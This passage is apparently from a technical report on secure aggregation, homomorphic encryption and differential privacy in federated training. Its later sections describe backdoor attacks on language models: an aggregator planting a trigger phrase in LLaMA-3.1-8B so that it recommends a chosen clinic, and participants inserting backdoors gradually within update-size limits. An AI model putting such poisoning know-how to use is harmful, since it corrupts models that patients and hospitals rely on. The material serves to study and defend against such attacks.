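The remedy is to split the private key so that nobody ever has all of it. Hosseini, Chen and Khisti (2025), in *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*, explain how this works in a lattice scheme. Each participant picks its own secret, and together they compute a public key that matches the sum of those secrets. With three participants, *s* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃, so the part of the decryption that needs the key also splits into three:

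*c*₁*s* = *c*₁*s*₁ + *c*₁*s*₂ + *c*₁*s*₃.

Each participant computes its own term for the encrypted sum and sends it in. Adding these terms to *c*₀ gives the total. Participants also add fresh noise to their terms, because otherwise anyone who knew *c*₁ could work out their secrets.

In this basic form, a single missing participant blocks decryption. Hosseini and colleagues solve this by having the participants give one another shares of their secrets during set-up, so that any *k* of them can decrypt. The shares are points on a random curve whose height at zero is the secret. Just as two points fix a straight line and three fix a parabola, *k* points fix this curve, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about the secret. If ten hospitals choose *k* = 7, training can continue with three of them offline, and the aggregator would need at least six hospitals to conspire with it to decrypt an update.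 A higher *k* protects better against conspiracy but tolerates fewer absences.

Splitting the key adds another exchange to every round. Each participant has to download *c*₁ of the encrypted sum, which is half the size of a ciphertext, and return a term of the same length. For a fully encrypted BERT, this could add up to 3.4 GB in each direction, though with LoRA it would be only about 8 MB.

POSEIDON, which Sinem Sav and colleagues published in 2020, uses split keys throughout training, so even the participants don't see the model's weights in plaintext. It trained a three-layer network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, divided among ten participants, in under two hours. An ordinary computer can do the same training without encryption in minutes.

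Split keys don't stop a malicious aggregator from exposing a single hospital's update. Hosseini and colleagues assume that the aggregator follows the protocol, but a malicious one could present one hospital's ciphertext as the sum. The other hospitals would then help to decrypt it, because they couldn't easily tell it from the real sum. To prevent this, the hospitals could exchange all the ciphertexts and repeat the addition themselves, which multiplies the traffic, or they could require attestation of the aggregator's software before they help to decrypt anything.

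## Secure aggregation: learning only the sum

Secure aggregation hides each participant's update from the aggregator mostly by ordinary addition. Each pair of participants agrees on a random mask of the same length as their updates. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the aggregator sums the masked updates. HEAR's noise cancels in a similar way, but every HEAR worker holds worker 0's key. In secure aggregation, only the two participants who share a mask can compute it, so hospitals that don't trust one another can use the method.

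Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed the standard protocol at Google and described it in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). Their example is a model that predicts the next word on a phone's keyboard. Some of the non-zero entries in one phone's gradient would reveal to the server which words its user had recently typed. The sum would reveal that somebody typed a word, but not who.

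### Masks that cancel

All messages pass through the server, because phones usually can't connect to one another directly. The protocol has five steps:

1. **Key agreement.** Each participant picks a secret number and publishes another number computed from it. Any two participants can then derive the same shared secret, but the server can't. In the classic version, one participant publishes *g*ᵃ and the other *g*ᵇ, both modulo a prime *p*, and each raises the other's number to its own secret power to get *g*ᵃᵇ. With *g* = 2, *p* = 13 and the secrets 4 and 5, they publish 3 and 6, and both arrive at 9. Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to search.
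2. **Pairwise masks.** Each pair uses its shared secret as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, such as AES in counter mode, which stretches it into a mask as long as the update. Neither participant ever sends the mask.
3. **Secret shares.** Each participant splits its secret number into shares, as in Hosseini and colleagues' scheme, so that any *t* participants can rebuild it. It encrypts one share for each of the others, and the server passes the shares on without being able to read them.
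4. **Masked upload.** Each participant applies its masks to its update and sends the result.
5. **Recovery.** If someone has dropped out, the server collects shares from the others and removes the masks that no longer cancel.

In the example below, three participants hold the values 5, 7 and 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 32.

| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
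| Value | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Mask shared by 1 and 2 | +9 | −9 | |
| Mask shared by 1 and 3 | +20 | | −20 |
| Mask shared by 2 and 3 | | +14 | −14 |
| Total | 34 | 12 | −30 |
| Upload, modulo 32 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

The uploads add up to 16, which is 5 + 7 + 4. Participants 1 and 3 upload the same number although their values differ. A masked value on its own gives no information about the original.

Suppose participant 3 loses its connection before uploading. The server's total is 2 + 12 = 14, which still includes the masks 20 and 14 that participant 3 would have subtracted. Participants 1 and 2 send the server their shares of participant 3's secret number. The server rebuilds the secret number, uses it to regenerate both masks, and subtracts them from the total. The masks add up to 34, which is 2 modulo 32, so the result is 14 − 2 = 12, the sum of 5 and 7.

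With shares, the server can complete the recovery using any *t* survivors. Participants 1 and 2 could have sent the two masks' seeds directly, but with many phones, some would drop out during the recovery, and the server would need another recovery for them, and perhaps another after that.

### Why a late participant needs a second mask

Participant 3 may only have been slow. If its upload, 2, arrives after the recovery, the server already knows both of its masks. Adding them back gives 2 + 34 = 36, which reduces to 4, participant 3's private value. An honest server could learn this value by accident because of a slow connection, and a malicious one could learn it deliberately by claiming that participant 3 had dropped out.

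Each participant therefore adds a second, personal mask, generated from a seed that it also splits into shares. If the personal masks are 11, 6 and 25, the uploads become 13, 18 and 27. For each participant, the server must ask the others for shares of the personal seed if the upload arrived, or shares of the secret number if it didn't. An honest participant never hands over both kinds of share for the same participant.

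When participant 3 is late, the server adds the other two uploads, 13 and 18, to get 31. It subtracts the personal masks of participants 1 and 2, which leaves 14, and then removes participant 3's pairwise masks, which leaves 12 as before. If participant 3's upload of 27 then arrives, the server can add back the pairwise masks to get 61, which is 29 modulo 32, but participant 3's personal mask of 25 still hides its value of 4.

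A malicious server could collect both kinds of share by telling some participants that number 3 had uploaded and others that it hadn't. To prevent this, each participant signs the list of uploads the server shows it, and reveals shares only after seeing *t* valid signatures on the same list. If three of ten hospitals conspire with the server, *t* = 7 is high enough. The server would need 14 signatures to get two conflicting lists accepted, but it could collect at most 13, one from each of the seven honest hospitals and two from each of the three dishonest ones.

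The signatures are useful only if the participants are real. A server that controlled the key exchange could group one hospital with nine invented ones, whose keys it would hold, and unmask the real hospital's update. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore require a directory of signing keys that the server can't forge. Exchanging keys in person is feasible for ten hospitals but not for millions of phones.

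Organisations with reliable machines may not need the recovery steps. *FederBoost* (2020), a design for training decision trees across large organisations, assumes that nobody drops out midway and uses a much simpler protocol. Hospitals using such a protocol have to repeat a round when a machine fails, and they should compute new updates first. Suppose participants 1 and 2 send the same values again under fresh masks, and the server gets a sum of 12. If participant 3's first upload then arrives, the server can complete the first sum, 16, and subtract 12 to get participant 3's value, 4.

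### Turning updates into integers

Masks cancel exactly only in whole-number arithmetic that wraps around, but updates consist of fractions. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), a workshop paper on an earlier version of the protocol, converts the updates to whole numbers by clipping, scaling and rounding them.

Suppose the participants agree on a range from −1 to 1 and on 16 bits per value. Each participant first clips, so that 1.3 becomes 1. It then maps the range onto the whole numbers from 0 to 65,535:

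integer = round((value + 1)/2 × 65,535).

The value 0.25 becomes 40,959 and −0.5 becomes 16,384. The server gets their sum, 57,343, and reverses the conversion by multiplying by 2/65,535 and subtracting 1 for each participant, which gives −0.250004 instead of −0.25. To do this, it needs the number of updates in the sum, which it can get by counting the participants who uploaded. Participants can also round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average, so that small errors don't all go in the same direction.

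The sum needs more room than a single value. In the example modulo 32, the values 15, 12 and 9 would add up to 36, which the server would read as 4. With *n* participants and 16-bit values, the number of possible totals is

*R* = *n* × 65,535 + 1.

For five participants, *R* is 327,676. Eighteen bits cover only 262,144 totals, so each masked value needs 19 bits. A thousand participants need 26.

Hospitals with different numbers of patients usually want a weighted average of their updates. Each hospital multiplies its update by its number of training examples and adds that number as an extra entry in the vector it sends. The server divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of examples, without learning how many examples any single hospital has.

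The masks add no error, so any loss of accuracy comes from clipping and rounding. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026), in *DISAGG*, trained five small models (44,400 to 297,000 trainable parameters) for 30 rounds and found the same accuracy with and without secure aggregation. They rounded the updates in both cases, so the comparison confirms that the sum is exact but doesn't measure the effect of rounding. They separately report that rounding does negligible harm when the modulus is at least 2³². BatchCrypt's results, from larger models, suggest that 16 bits per value is enough and 8 may not be. Clipping cuts off large values that matter if the range is too narrow, but too wide a range wastes precision on values that never occur.

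### The cost in participants and vector length

For *n* participants and updates with *m* entries, each participant's traffic grows in proportion to *n* + *m*. With 1,024 participants and about a million 16-bit entries, each participant transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from sending each entry in 26 bits instead of 16 to leave room for the sum, which alone multiplies traffic by 1.625. The keys and shares add only 0.11 times the unprotected traffic.

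Computation grows faster. Each participant generates a full-length mask for every other participant, which takes work that grows with *mn*, and makes shares, which adds work that grows with *n*². The server's work depends on how many participants drop out. If *d* do, it has to regenerate the mask between each of them and each survivor, or *d*(*n* − *d*) masks. With 1,000 participants, that is 90,000 masks for 100 dropouts and 210,000 for 300.

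Bonawitz and colleagues measured this on a prototype that used one processor core, with 100,000 entries per update.

| Participants | Dropouts | Server's computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | 2.0 s |
| 500 | 10% | 62 s |
| 500 | 30% | 143 s |
| 1,000 | None | 4.9 s |
| 1,000 | 10% | 181 s |
| 1,000 | 30% | 414 s |

A participant needed 0.8 seconds in a group of 500 and 1.7 seconds in a group of 1,000, and dropouts barely changed these times. Nearly all the time went into generating masks, work that a server can spread over many cores. In a separate test between data centres, a sum over 1,000 participants took 28 seconds, including network delays and waiting.

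### Fewer masks, fewer rounds

Participants can reduce their work by sharing masks with fewer others. In *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (2020), Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues have each participant share masks only with a small set of neighbours, whose number grows with the logarithm of *n*. They calculate that, if the server follows the protocol, each of a billion participants would do only as much work as each of a thousand does in the original protocol. The shared masks must link all participants, directly or through others. If ten hospitals formed two groups of five with no masks shared between them, each group's masks would cancel separately and the server would learn two sums instead of one.

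One set-up can also serve more than one round. Flamingo, a 2023 protocol, keeps keys across training rounds and has a small committee of participants remove leftover masks. After the set-up, Flamingo needs three exchanges per sum, according to *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), which presents a later protocol that also checks the participants' inputs. Flamingo also needs a key directory for all participants and a schedule that fixes in advance who takes part in each round. These requirements suit ten hospitals better than phones, whose owners may unplug them at any time.

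For phones, waiting for other participants can be a bigger problem than computation. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a server that ten phones contact every second. Gathering 10,000 phones takes over 15 minutes, and some of the first may have dropped out by then. If participants must know their partners before they can mask anything, the early ones have to wait.

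Willow removes the wait by letting each participant encrypt its update under its own short key, with a scheme in which adding ciphertexts adds both the keys and the values. Without the small random errors that make the real scheme secure, a ciphertext is *c* = *a* × *k* + *x*, where *a* is public, *k* is the key and *x* is the value. With *a* = 7 and arithmetic modulo 100, the value 12 under key 3 becomes 33, and the value 30 under key 5 becomes 65. The ciphertexts sum to 98 and the keys to 8. Subtracting 7 × 8 = 56 from 98 leaves 42, the sum of the values, so the server needs only the sum of the keys to decrypt it.

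Each participant sends its encrypted update and, in the same message, its key encrypted for a committee. The server adds up the encrypted updates and, separately, the encrypted keys. The committee then decrypts the sum of the keys, using a private key split among its members. A key is much shorter than an update, so the committee's work doesn't grow with the size of the model.

A dishonest participant who conspired with the server and saw the other encrypted keys could submit the negative of their sum, cancelling everything except the key of the next person to join. Willow therefore requires each participant to prove that it knows the key it submits. In the version for a malicious server, a second committee checks that the server has included each contribution at most once and isn't asking to decrypt a small subset. This prevents an attack possible in Hosseini and colleagues' split-key scheme,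 where an aggregator can pass off one hospital's ciphertext as the sum.

With 1,000 participants, a Willow participant uploads about 440 KB to send 100,000 16-bit entries, which would take 200 KB unencrypted. With 10 million entries, it uploads 34 MB instead of 20 MB.

OPA, another protocol from 2024, also needs only one message from each participant and relies on a committee, but it requires heavy computation. Mehmood and colleagues measured 298 seconds for 100,000 participants and 100,000 entries, 211 of them on the server. They left OPA out of a training test on a model with 1.1 million parameters because it needed too much memory.

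Their own protocol, DisAgg, uses no masks. Each participant splits the update itself into shares and sends one to each member of a committee, whose members add up the shares they receive. Suppose one participant hides 5 as the height at zero of the line 5 + 3*x*, and another hides 7 in 7 + 2*x*. The first committee member receives the heights at *x* = 1, 8 and 9, and reports 17. The second receives the heights at *x* = 2, 11 and 11, and reports 22. The server draws the line through 17 and 22, and its height at zero is 12. Neither committee member has learned anything about the 5 or the 7.

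DisAgg took 65 seconds, compared with 298 for OPA, but its committee members have to download far more data. For a million participants and a million entries, Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each member downloads 12 GB in the fastest configuration, against 32 MB in OPA. They can reduce this to about 269 MB, but by their formulas that requires a committee of more than 50,000 phones. When they simulated a group in which a tenth of the phones had slow 3G connections and the server waited for them, DisAgg was slower than OPA. DisAgg also offers less protection than Willow's stronger version, because it assumes that the server follows the protocol.

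### From 100,000 entries to billions of parameters

| Protocol | Participants | Entries per update | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masks (2017) | 1,000 | 100,000 | Measured on a prototype |
| Willow | 1,000 to 10 million | 10 million | Upload size only |
| OPA and DisAgg | 100,000 | 100,000 | Measured computation, estimated network time |
| OPA and DisAgg | 1 million | 1 million | Estimated from formulas |

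Language models are much larger than this. The 128-million-parameter model from the earlier examples has 1,280 times as many entries as the 2017 prototype handled, and Llama 2, at 6.74 billion parameters, has 67,400 times as many. The tests do cover updates the size of Jin and colleagues' LoRA update for BERT, which held roughly 260,000 values, judging by its encrypted size.

These papers mostly target thousands of phones with small models, whereas a group of hospitals or companies training a language model would have few participants and very long updates. Having fewer participants reduces the overhead. Ten participants need 20 bits per value, so a full Llama 2 update would grow from 13.5 GB to 16.9 GB. At the 15.6 MB per second that Jin and colleagues used, the upload would take 18 minutes, while their encrypted version would take more than seven hours. Each participant would also generate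 ten masks, which would take one core about 15 minutes at the 2017 prototype's speed.

None of the papers tested anything of this size, so memory limits or network failures could make the method slower than estimated. Even if the estimate holds, the method would suit participants who train alone for hours between exchanges but would be far too slow to use after every training step.

### Compared with homomorphic encryption

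The next table compares the two approaches for ten participants and the model with 128 million parameters, whose unprotected update is 256 MB.

| | Pairwise masks | Packed Paillier, shared key | CKKS, split key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload per participant | 320 MB | About 640 MB | About 8.3 GB, plus 4.2 GB to help decrypt |
| A participant drops out before uploading | The others send shares so that the server can remove its masks | The aggregator adds up the rest | The aggregator adds up the rest, and enough of the others must help decrypt |
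| Who sees the sum | The aggregator | The participants | Whoever collects the decryption terms |

Masking clearly requires less traffic. The keys and shares for ten participants are about 2 KB each, so almost all of the increase from 256 to 320 MB is headroom. Masking also requires less computation, since generating a mask takes about as much work as encrypting the same amount of data with AES.

Homomorphic encryption makes dropouts easier to handle because each ciphertext is independent, so a missing one requires no correction. This is a large advantage for phones and explains why Willow encrypts instead of masking. Willow's committee also doesn't have to process the model-length ciphertexts that make an ordinary split key inefficient.

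Who sees the sum matters most when the participants want to keep the model secret from the aggregator. An aggregator that has the starting weights and every sum can compute each new version of the model. This may not matter to hospitals that fine-tune a public model for their own use and run the aggregator at one of their sites. Companies that rent their aggregator from a cloud provider would probably object to the provider having the model. They could use homomorphic encryption and keep the key among themselves, or use masks and run the aggregator in a trusted execution environment.

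A single owner whose workers all trust one another gains nothing by adding secure aggregation to encrypted links. The machines that sum the gradients belong to the owner, so there is nobody to hide individual gradients from. Masking would add headroom to every message, and the links would still need AES-GCM to detect tampering. Masks also can't replace confidential computing as protection against a cloud operator that can read the workers' memory, because that memory holds both the unmasked gradients and the keys. If the owner wants an untrusted switch to add the gradients, HEAR is the simpler choice.

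## What secure aggregation leaves open: leaks from the sum and poisoned updates

Secure aggregation can work as designed and still expose a participant, because the aggregator obtains the sum of the updates and can sometimes recover one participant's update from it. The masks also prevent the aggregator from inspecting individual updates, so a participant can submit a harmful one unnoticed.

### From the sum to one participant's update

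With two participants, secure aggregation doesn't hide either one's update from the other. If the sum is 12 and one hospital submitted 5, it knows that the other submitted 7. In a larger group, participants who collude can subtract all their own updates from the sum, leaving the combined update of the honest participants. If three of ten hospitals share what they know with the aggregator, each of the others is hidden in a group of seven.

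An aggregator that invents the other nine participants, as described earlier, reduces this group to one. It can also shrink a group of real participants by telling some of them that the others are offline. İşler, van Kempen and colleagues (2025), in *FedPoP*, call this a deceiving attack and describe an earlier remedy that requires the server to announce on a public ledger who is online, which also makes the participants' identities public. The signed lists in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol avoid this disclosure, but they only guarantee that the sum covers at least *t* participants.

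The aggregator can also keep the group unchanged but send its members different models. Many networks contain units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. If the aggregator sets the biases of a layer of these units to −1,000, they all output zero and small changes to the layer's weights have no effect, so every entry of the layer's gradient is zero. If it sends this model to nine hospitals and a normal one to the tenth, the nine contribute only zeros for that layer, and the layer's sum is the tenth hospital's gradient. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini and colleagues, 2021) showed that an aggregator sending different models can recover individual updates exactly and tell whose they are, however many participants there are.

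Even an aggregator that follows the protocol can learn individual values by comparing sums from different rounds. Suppose three hospitals have the values 5, 7 and 4, and a different one misses each of three rounds. The sums are 12, 9 and 11. They add up to 32, which counts every hospital twice, so the total for all three is 16. Subtracting each round's sum from 16 gives the value of the hospital that missed that round.

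Real updates change between rounds, so this method can only estimate what stays the same, such as the kind of text a hospital holds. Some features evidently do persist, because in *IntraShuffler* (2026) a curious server linked updates from the same participant across rounds even though the participants had added noise. But that server saw individual updates, and linking participants through sums alone should be harder.

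### Inverting the sum itself

An aggregator that can invert the sum of updates may not need to isolate any one participant's update. Zhu and colleagues, whose malicious aggregator made a medical model recommend a chosen clinic, repeated their attack with an aggregator that saw only summed updates. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B with four participants on mental-health conversations, and with six on medical questions from three sources. By default, each participant took four training steps on five question-and-answer pairs before each exchange. The trigger phrase worked 98 to 100% of the time.

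That success rate is weak evidence that the inversion worked, since the trigger also worked 93% of the time in an earlier test with invented text. The quality of ordinary answers is better evidence. Invented text had damaged it badly, but here it didn't fall when the participants trained all the weights. Another AI model scored the mental-health answers 8.61 out of 10 after the attack and 8.44 without it, and the medical answers 7.64 and 7.29. The sums therefore seem to have revealed the subject and vocabulary of the training data. The attack collects likely words and has a language model write plausible examples around them, without trying to recover exact sentences.

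Exact recovery depends on how many tokens the sum mixes. Zhu and colleagues counted about 3,800 tokens in one participant's update. Four such updates contain about 15,200 tokens, or 3.7 times the model's hidden dimension of 4,096. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack worked at up to four times the hidden dimension, so it could work on the sum of four hospitals' updates, though their result may not carry over to this model and data.

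### Group size and matching models

A minimum group size should therefore count tokens from honest participants as well as the participants themselves. At 3,800 tokens each, five honest hospitals would contribute 19,000, just over four times the hidden dimension, the point at which one attack stopped working. That leaves no safety margin. A high minimum can also delay training, because a round cannot finish until enough participants are online. Preventing comparisons between rounds would require the same hospitals to take part every time, so a single absence would hold up everyone.

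Checking for different models takes much less work. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) says that this attack requires only slight changes on the server, and recommends that participants verify that they all received the same model. Each participant can compute a hash of the model (a fingerprint of about 32 bytes), sign it, and compare it with the others' before uploading. Participants can also mix the hash into the seed of every pairwise mask. If two of them have different models, their masks won't cancel, and the aggregator gets a meaningless total.

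A server can alter the model to make everyone's updates more revealing and still send everyone the same copy, so matching hashes don't prove that the model is harmless.

### Differential privacy and epsilon

Larger groups make attacks harder but set no limit on what a sum can reveal. Differential privacy does set one. It compares two runs that are identical except that one participant is missing from one of them. A procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

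P(result in *S*, with the participant) ≤ e^ε × P(result in *S*, without the participant) + δ,

and the same holds with the two runs swapped. Epsilon (ε) is the privacy parameter, and smaller values give stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, such as one in a million. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 0.1 means that taking part can raise the probability of any result by at most 11%. An ε of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, so an observer who started with even odds on whether a hospital took part could become at most 73% sure. The definition can also protect single records instead of whole participants, which is a weaker promise.

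To meet it, each participant shrinks its update if the update's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit *C*. Random noise with a standard deviation of σ*C* is then added to every entry of the sum. Adding more noise lowers ε, and each additional round raises it.

If the aggregator adds the noise, it sees the exact sum first, so participants who don't trust it have to add the noise themselves. If each of *n* participants adds the full amount, the noise in the sum is √*n* times larger than necessary, or 3.2 times for ten hospitals. They can instead add σ*C*/√*n* each, which gives the right total. But participants who collude can subtract their own noise from the sum. To protect against three colluders among ten participants, each must add σ*C*/√7, which gives the sum 20% more noise than it would need if nobody colluded.

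The participants can avoid this excess by generating the noise jointly, without any of them seeing the result. *Secure Noise Sampling for Differentially Private Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Fang et al., 2025) reports that 16 parties need 0.06 seconds and 11.59 MB of traffic for each noise sample. If every entry needed its own sample, a LoRA update with 260,000 entries would take more than four hours and 3 TB of traffic, unless producing many samples together saved work.

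### How much accuracy the noise costs

In 2021, Da Yu and colleagues published one of the better results for language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 87.8% of the time with an ε of 6.7, compared with 90.2% without differential privacy. That 2.4-point loss is small, but an ε of 6.7 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 800. The guarantee also covers only single training examples, and they trained the model in one place rather than across several organisations.

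Zhu and colleagues had far less success when participants added noise to updates for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Training stayed stable only up to a σ of 0.0001, and even that much noise lowered the answer-quality score from 7.69 to 3.69. They describe it as light noise, not practical differential privacy, and give no ε. With σ this small, ε for one round is roughly 1/(2σ²), or 50 million, which is too large to give any meaningful privacy guarantee.

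The number of entries explains much of the damage. Noise of 0.0001*C* in each of 8 billion entries has a total length of

0.0001*C* × √8,000,000,000 ≈ 9*C*,

nine times that of the longest update allowed. Training fewer parameters reduces this, but LoRA brings a difficulty of its own. Its change to the model is the product of two matrices, and if both carry noise, the product contains noise multiplied by noise. Keeping one matrix fixed avoids the problem but limits what the model can learn, and Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix*, look for a way to train both.

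A strong privacy guarantee for whole participants requires adding noise. With thousands of phones, the noise needed to protect one phone is spread over thousands of updates, but ten hospitals have too few updates to average it away. The hospitals would more realistically protect individual patient records, by limiting each record's influence during local training and adding noise to mask it.

### Noise inside all-reduce

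DPAR applies the idea to all-reduce on supercomputers. The project page *Scalable and Resilient Advanced Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* lists it as a paper by Hao Qi and colleagues at SC 2025, a supercomputing conference. Each worker adds random noise to its gradient and sends the result through an ordinary all-reduce. Workers exchange no keys and decrypt nothing, so a conspiring worker cannot remove anyone else's noise. With *N* workers, the noise in the total grows with √*N*, so the noise in the average shrinks by the same factor. For 2,048 workers, it is about 45 times smaller than the noise each worker added.

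OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary, reports that DPAR adds 12.2% overhead for the image classifier ResNet-152, against 48.6% for HEAR, and is up to 34.7% faster. The two overheads imply that it is about 32% faster, so these figures need checking against the paper. The summary gives no ε and no accuracy for a trained model, and without them the speed is little evidence of whether the method is useful.

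For a single owner, DPAR can't replace encryption. All the workers apply the noisy total unchanged, so an eavesdropper can still reconstruct the model from the totals and the starting weights.

### Poisoned updates that the aggregator cannot see

Suppose five participants submit the values 2, 3, 2, 4 and 100 for one entry of the gradient, and the last is an attack. The average is 22.2, far from anything the honest participants sent. An aggregator that sees the individual values can take the median instead, which is 3.

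It could also use Krum, a 2017 rule that chooses one update to represent them all. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *f* is the number of dishonest participants it should tolerate, and picks the update with the lowest total. With *n* = 5 and *f* = 1, each update is compared with its two nearest neighbours. The value 2 scores 0² + 1² = 1, while 100 scores 96² + 97² = 18,625, so Krum picks 2.

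With secure aggregation, the aggregator can recover only the total, 111, which five honest values near 22 would also produce. It can't calculate a median or a distance from the total alone.

A compromise is to split the participants into groups, sum each group securely and take the median of the groups' averages. If ten hospitals form five pairs, one attacker spoils only one average. But a sum of two updates hides very little, and with larger groups the aggregator has fewer averages to compare. The median and Krum can also discard an honest hospital's update if it is unusual because the hospital's patients differ from those elsewhere.

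### Proving that a hidden update is small

Participants can instead prove that their updates stay within a limit, using zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The participant starts with a commitment, a number that fixes a value *x* without disclosing it:

C(*x*, *r*) = *g*ˣ*h*ʳ mod *p*,

where *r* is random and the other numbers are public. With *g* = 2, *h* = 3 and *p* = 23, the value 5 with *r* = 2 gives 12, and the value 4 with *r* = 3 gives 18. Their product is 9 modulo 23, which is also the commitment to the sum, 9, with *r* = 5. An aggregator can therefore check a sum against the product of the commitments, without opening any of them.

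To prove that a committed value lies between 0 and 7, the participant commits to the value's three binary digits and proves that each digit *d* satisfies *d*(*d* − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. It also proves that the digits add up to the value, as the digits 101 give 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. The same kind of proof, applied to the sum of the squared entries, limits the length of the whole update.

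Four research groups have built such checks into secure aggregation. The next table follows the comparison by Ma and colleagues, who designed Armadillo. Here *n* is the number of participants, *m* the number of entries in an update and *c* the size of a committee that helps with decryption.

| Protocol | Rounds of messages | Participant's work grows with | What it can check | If a participant cheats |
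|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 4 | *mn*² | Any rule the designers choose | The sum leaves it out |
| RoFL | 6 | *m* log *n* | Largest entry, total length | The round stops |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | *m* log *n* | Largest entry, total length | The round stops |
| ACORN-robust | 6 + log *n* | *m* log *n* + log² *n* | Largest entry, total length | The sum leaves it out |
| Armadillo | 3 | *m* + *c* (committee members: *n* + *c*) | Largest entry, total length | The sum leaves it out |

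RoFL and ACORN-detect let a single dishonest participant block training by failing its proof every time. EIFFeL avoids this, but its work grows with the square of the number of participants, which is tolerable for ten hospitals but not for thousands of phones. The EIFFeL paper reports 2.4 seconds per training step for a small classifier of handwritten digits with 100 participants, 10 of them dishonest.

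ACORN-robust takes 9 to 13 rounds of messages for 1,000 participants, and the server has to wait for slow participants in each round. Armadillo always takes three rounds. Its participants encrypt their updates much as in Willow, and because this encryption is mostly simple linear arithmetic, proving that it was done correctly takes little computation. A participant does about 1.6 times as much computation as in ACORN-robust, but the sum finishes up to 8.9 times sooner.

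Ma and colleagues chose settings for at most 5% dishonest participants and 5% dropouts. Five percent of ten hospitals is less than one hospital, so a group that size would need different settings. Armadillo also assumes that the server follows the protocol. According to Ma and colleagues, some earlier designs claim privacy against a malicious server, but nobody has proved that the claim still holds once checks on updates are added. Hospitals that fear both a dishonest partner and a malicious server therefore have no proven protocol of this kind.

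### Why a small update can carry a backdoor

Limiting an update's size doesn't restrict what the model learns from it. A backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger, and honest participants' data may contain no such inputs, so their updates do little to counteract it. The change needed to insert a backdoor can also be small. When Zhu and colleagues' aggregator inserted one, the change to the model's first and last five layers had a length of 0.419, compared with 0.144 in an ordinary round.

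A dishonest participant has less influence than the aggregator because its update is averaged with the others. If ten hospitals limited each update to 0.5 over the same layers, one of them could move the average by only 0.05 per round. It would need nine rounds to move the model by 0.419, provided the others didn't undo the change. The limit prevents an attacker from making a change this large in one round, but not from making it gradually in a run that lasts hundreds of rounds.

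Fine-tuning on clean data weakens the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned model this way, with five question-and-answer pairs per step. The trigger's success rate fell from 95% to 80% after 20 steps, 42% after 40 and 8% after 100. Hospitals could do this before putting a shared model into use, but each would end up with a slightly different version. The method may work less well against a participant who reinforces the backdoor in every round, which this experiment didn't test.

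### Catching an aggregator that returns a false sum

The aggregator can poison the model more directly by returning something other than the true sum. Participants can't recalculate the sum because they don't have one another's updates, but they can check it with a tag. In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026), participants share a secret list of random numbers, one for each entry in an update. Each participant multiplies each entry in its update by the matching number and adds up the products to get its tag.

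If the secret list is (3, 5), the update (2, 1) has the tag 6 + 5 = 11, and the update (4, 6) has the tag 12 + 30 = 42. The true sum is (6, 7), whose tag is 18 + 35 = 53, which equals 11 + 42. A false sum of (7, 7) would have the tag 56, so the participants would reject it. In practice, this arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. The check works only while the list stays secret, because an aggregator that knew the list could add (5, −3) to the sum without changing the tag, since 15 − 15 = 0.

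A tag is a single number, however long the update is. For an update with 20,000 entries, a participant needs 18 milliseconds to prepare its upload and 9.5 milliseconds to verify the result. If both times grow in proportion to the number of entries, a model with 128 million parameters would need about two minutes for preparation and one minute for verification.

The scheme uses two servers. Each participant shares a key with the second server, uses it to generate a pseudorandom list, and subtracts that list from its update before sending the result to the first server. The second server can generate the same list, so the participant uploads no more than it would without protection, and neither server sees an update or the finished model. Each server also supplies a random seed for the starting weights, so that neither can plant a backdoor in the initial model.

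All of this fails if the two servers cooperate. Ma and colleagues doubt that the arrangement is realistic, because one organisation rarely keeps two of its own servers truly separate, and using an outside server adds work and risk. A group of hospitals may find it easier, since two of them could run one server each. But Zhou also assumes that participants follow the protocol. If a single hospital gave the secret list to the first server, that server could forge a sum that passes every check.

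Earlier schemes are another reason for caution. Zhou lists VOSA, whose security other researchers have broken, and VerSA, which has known flaws. OPSA, which the new scheme outperforms, depends on trusted execution environments. In *Secure and Efficient Federated Learning with Adaptive Differential Privacy*, Seyedi, Rahmati and Seyedi (2026) propose combining verifiable sums with differential privacy, because cryptographic schemes usually lack a formal limit on what the sum itself reveals.

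A verified sum protects the released model only if the participants apply it themselves, because an aggregator can still change the model after the last round, as the one in Zhu and colleagues' study did to insert a backdoor. Participants can avoid this by adding the last verified sum to their own copy of the previous model. If they accept the server's version instead, they can compare the size of the final change with earlier ones. The backdoor made that change 2.4 to 2.9 times larger than usual, but Zhu and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about the check could keep the change within the normal range.

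## Building a training cluster on zero-trust principles

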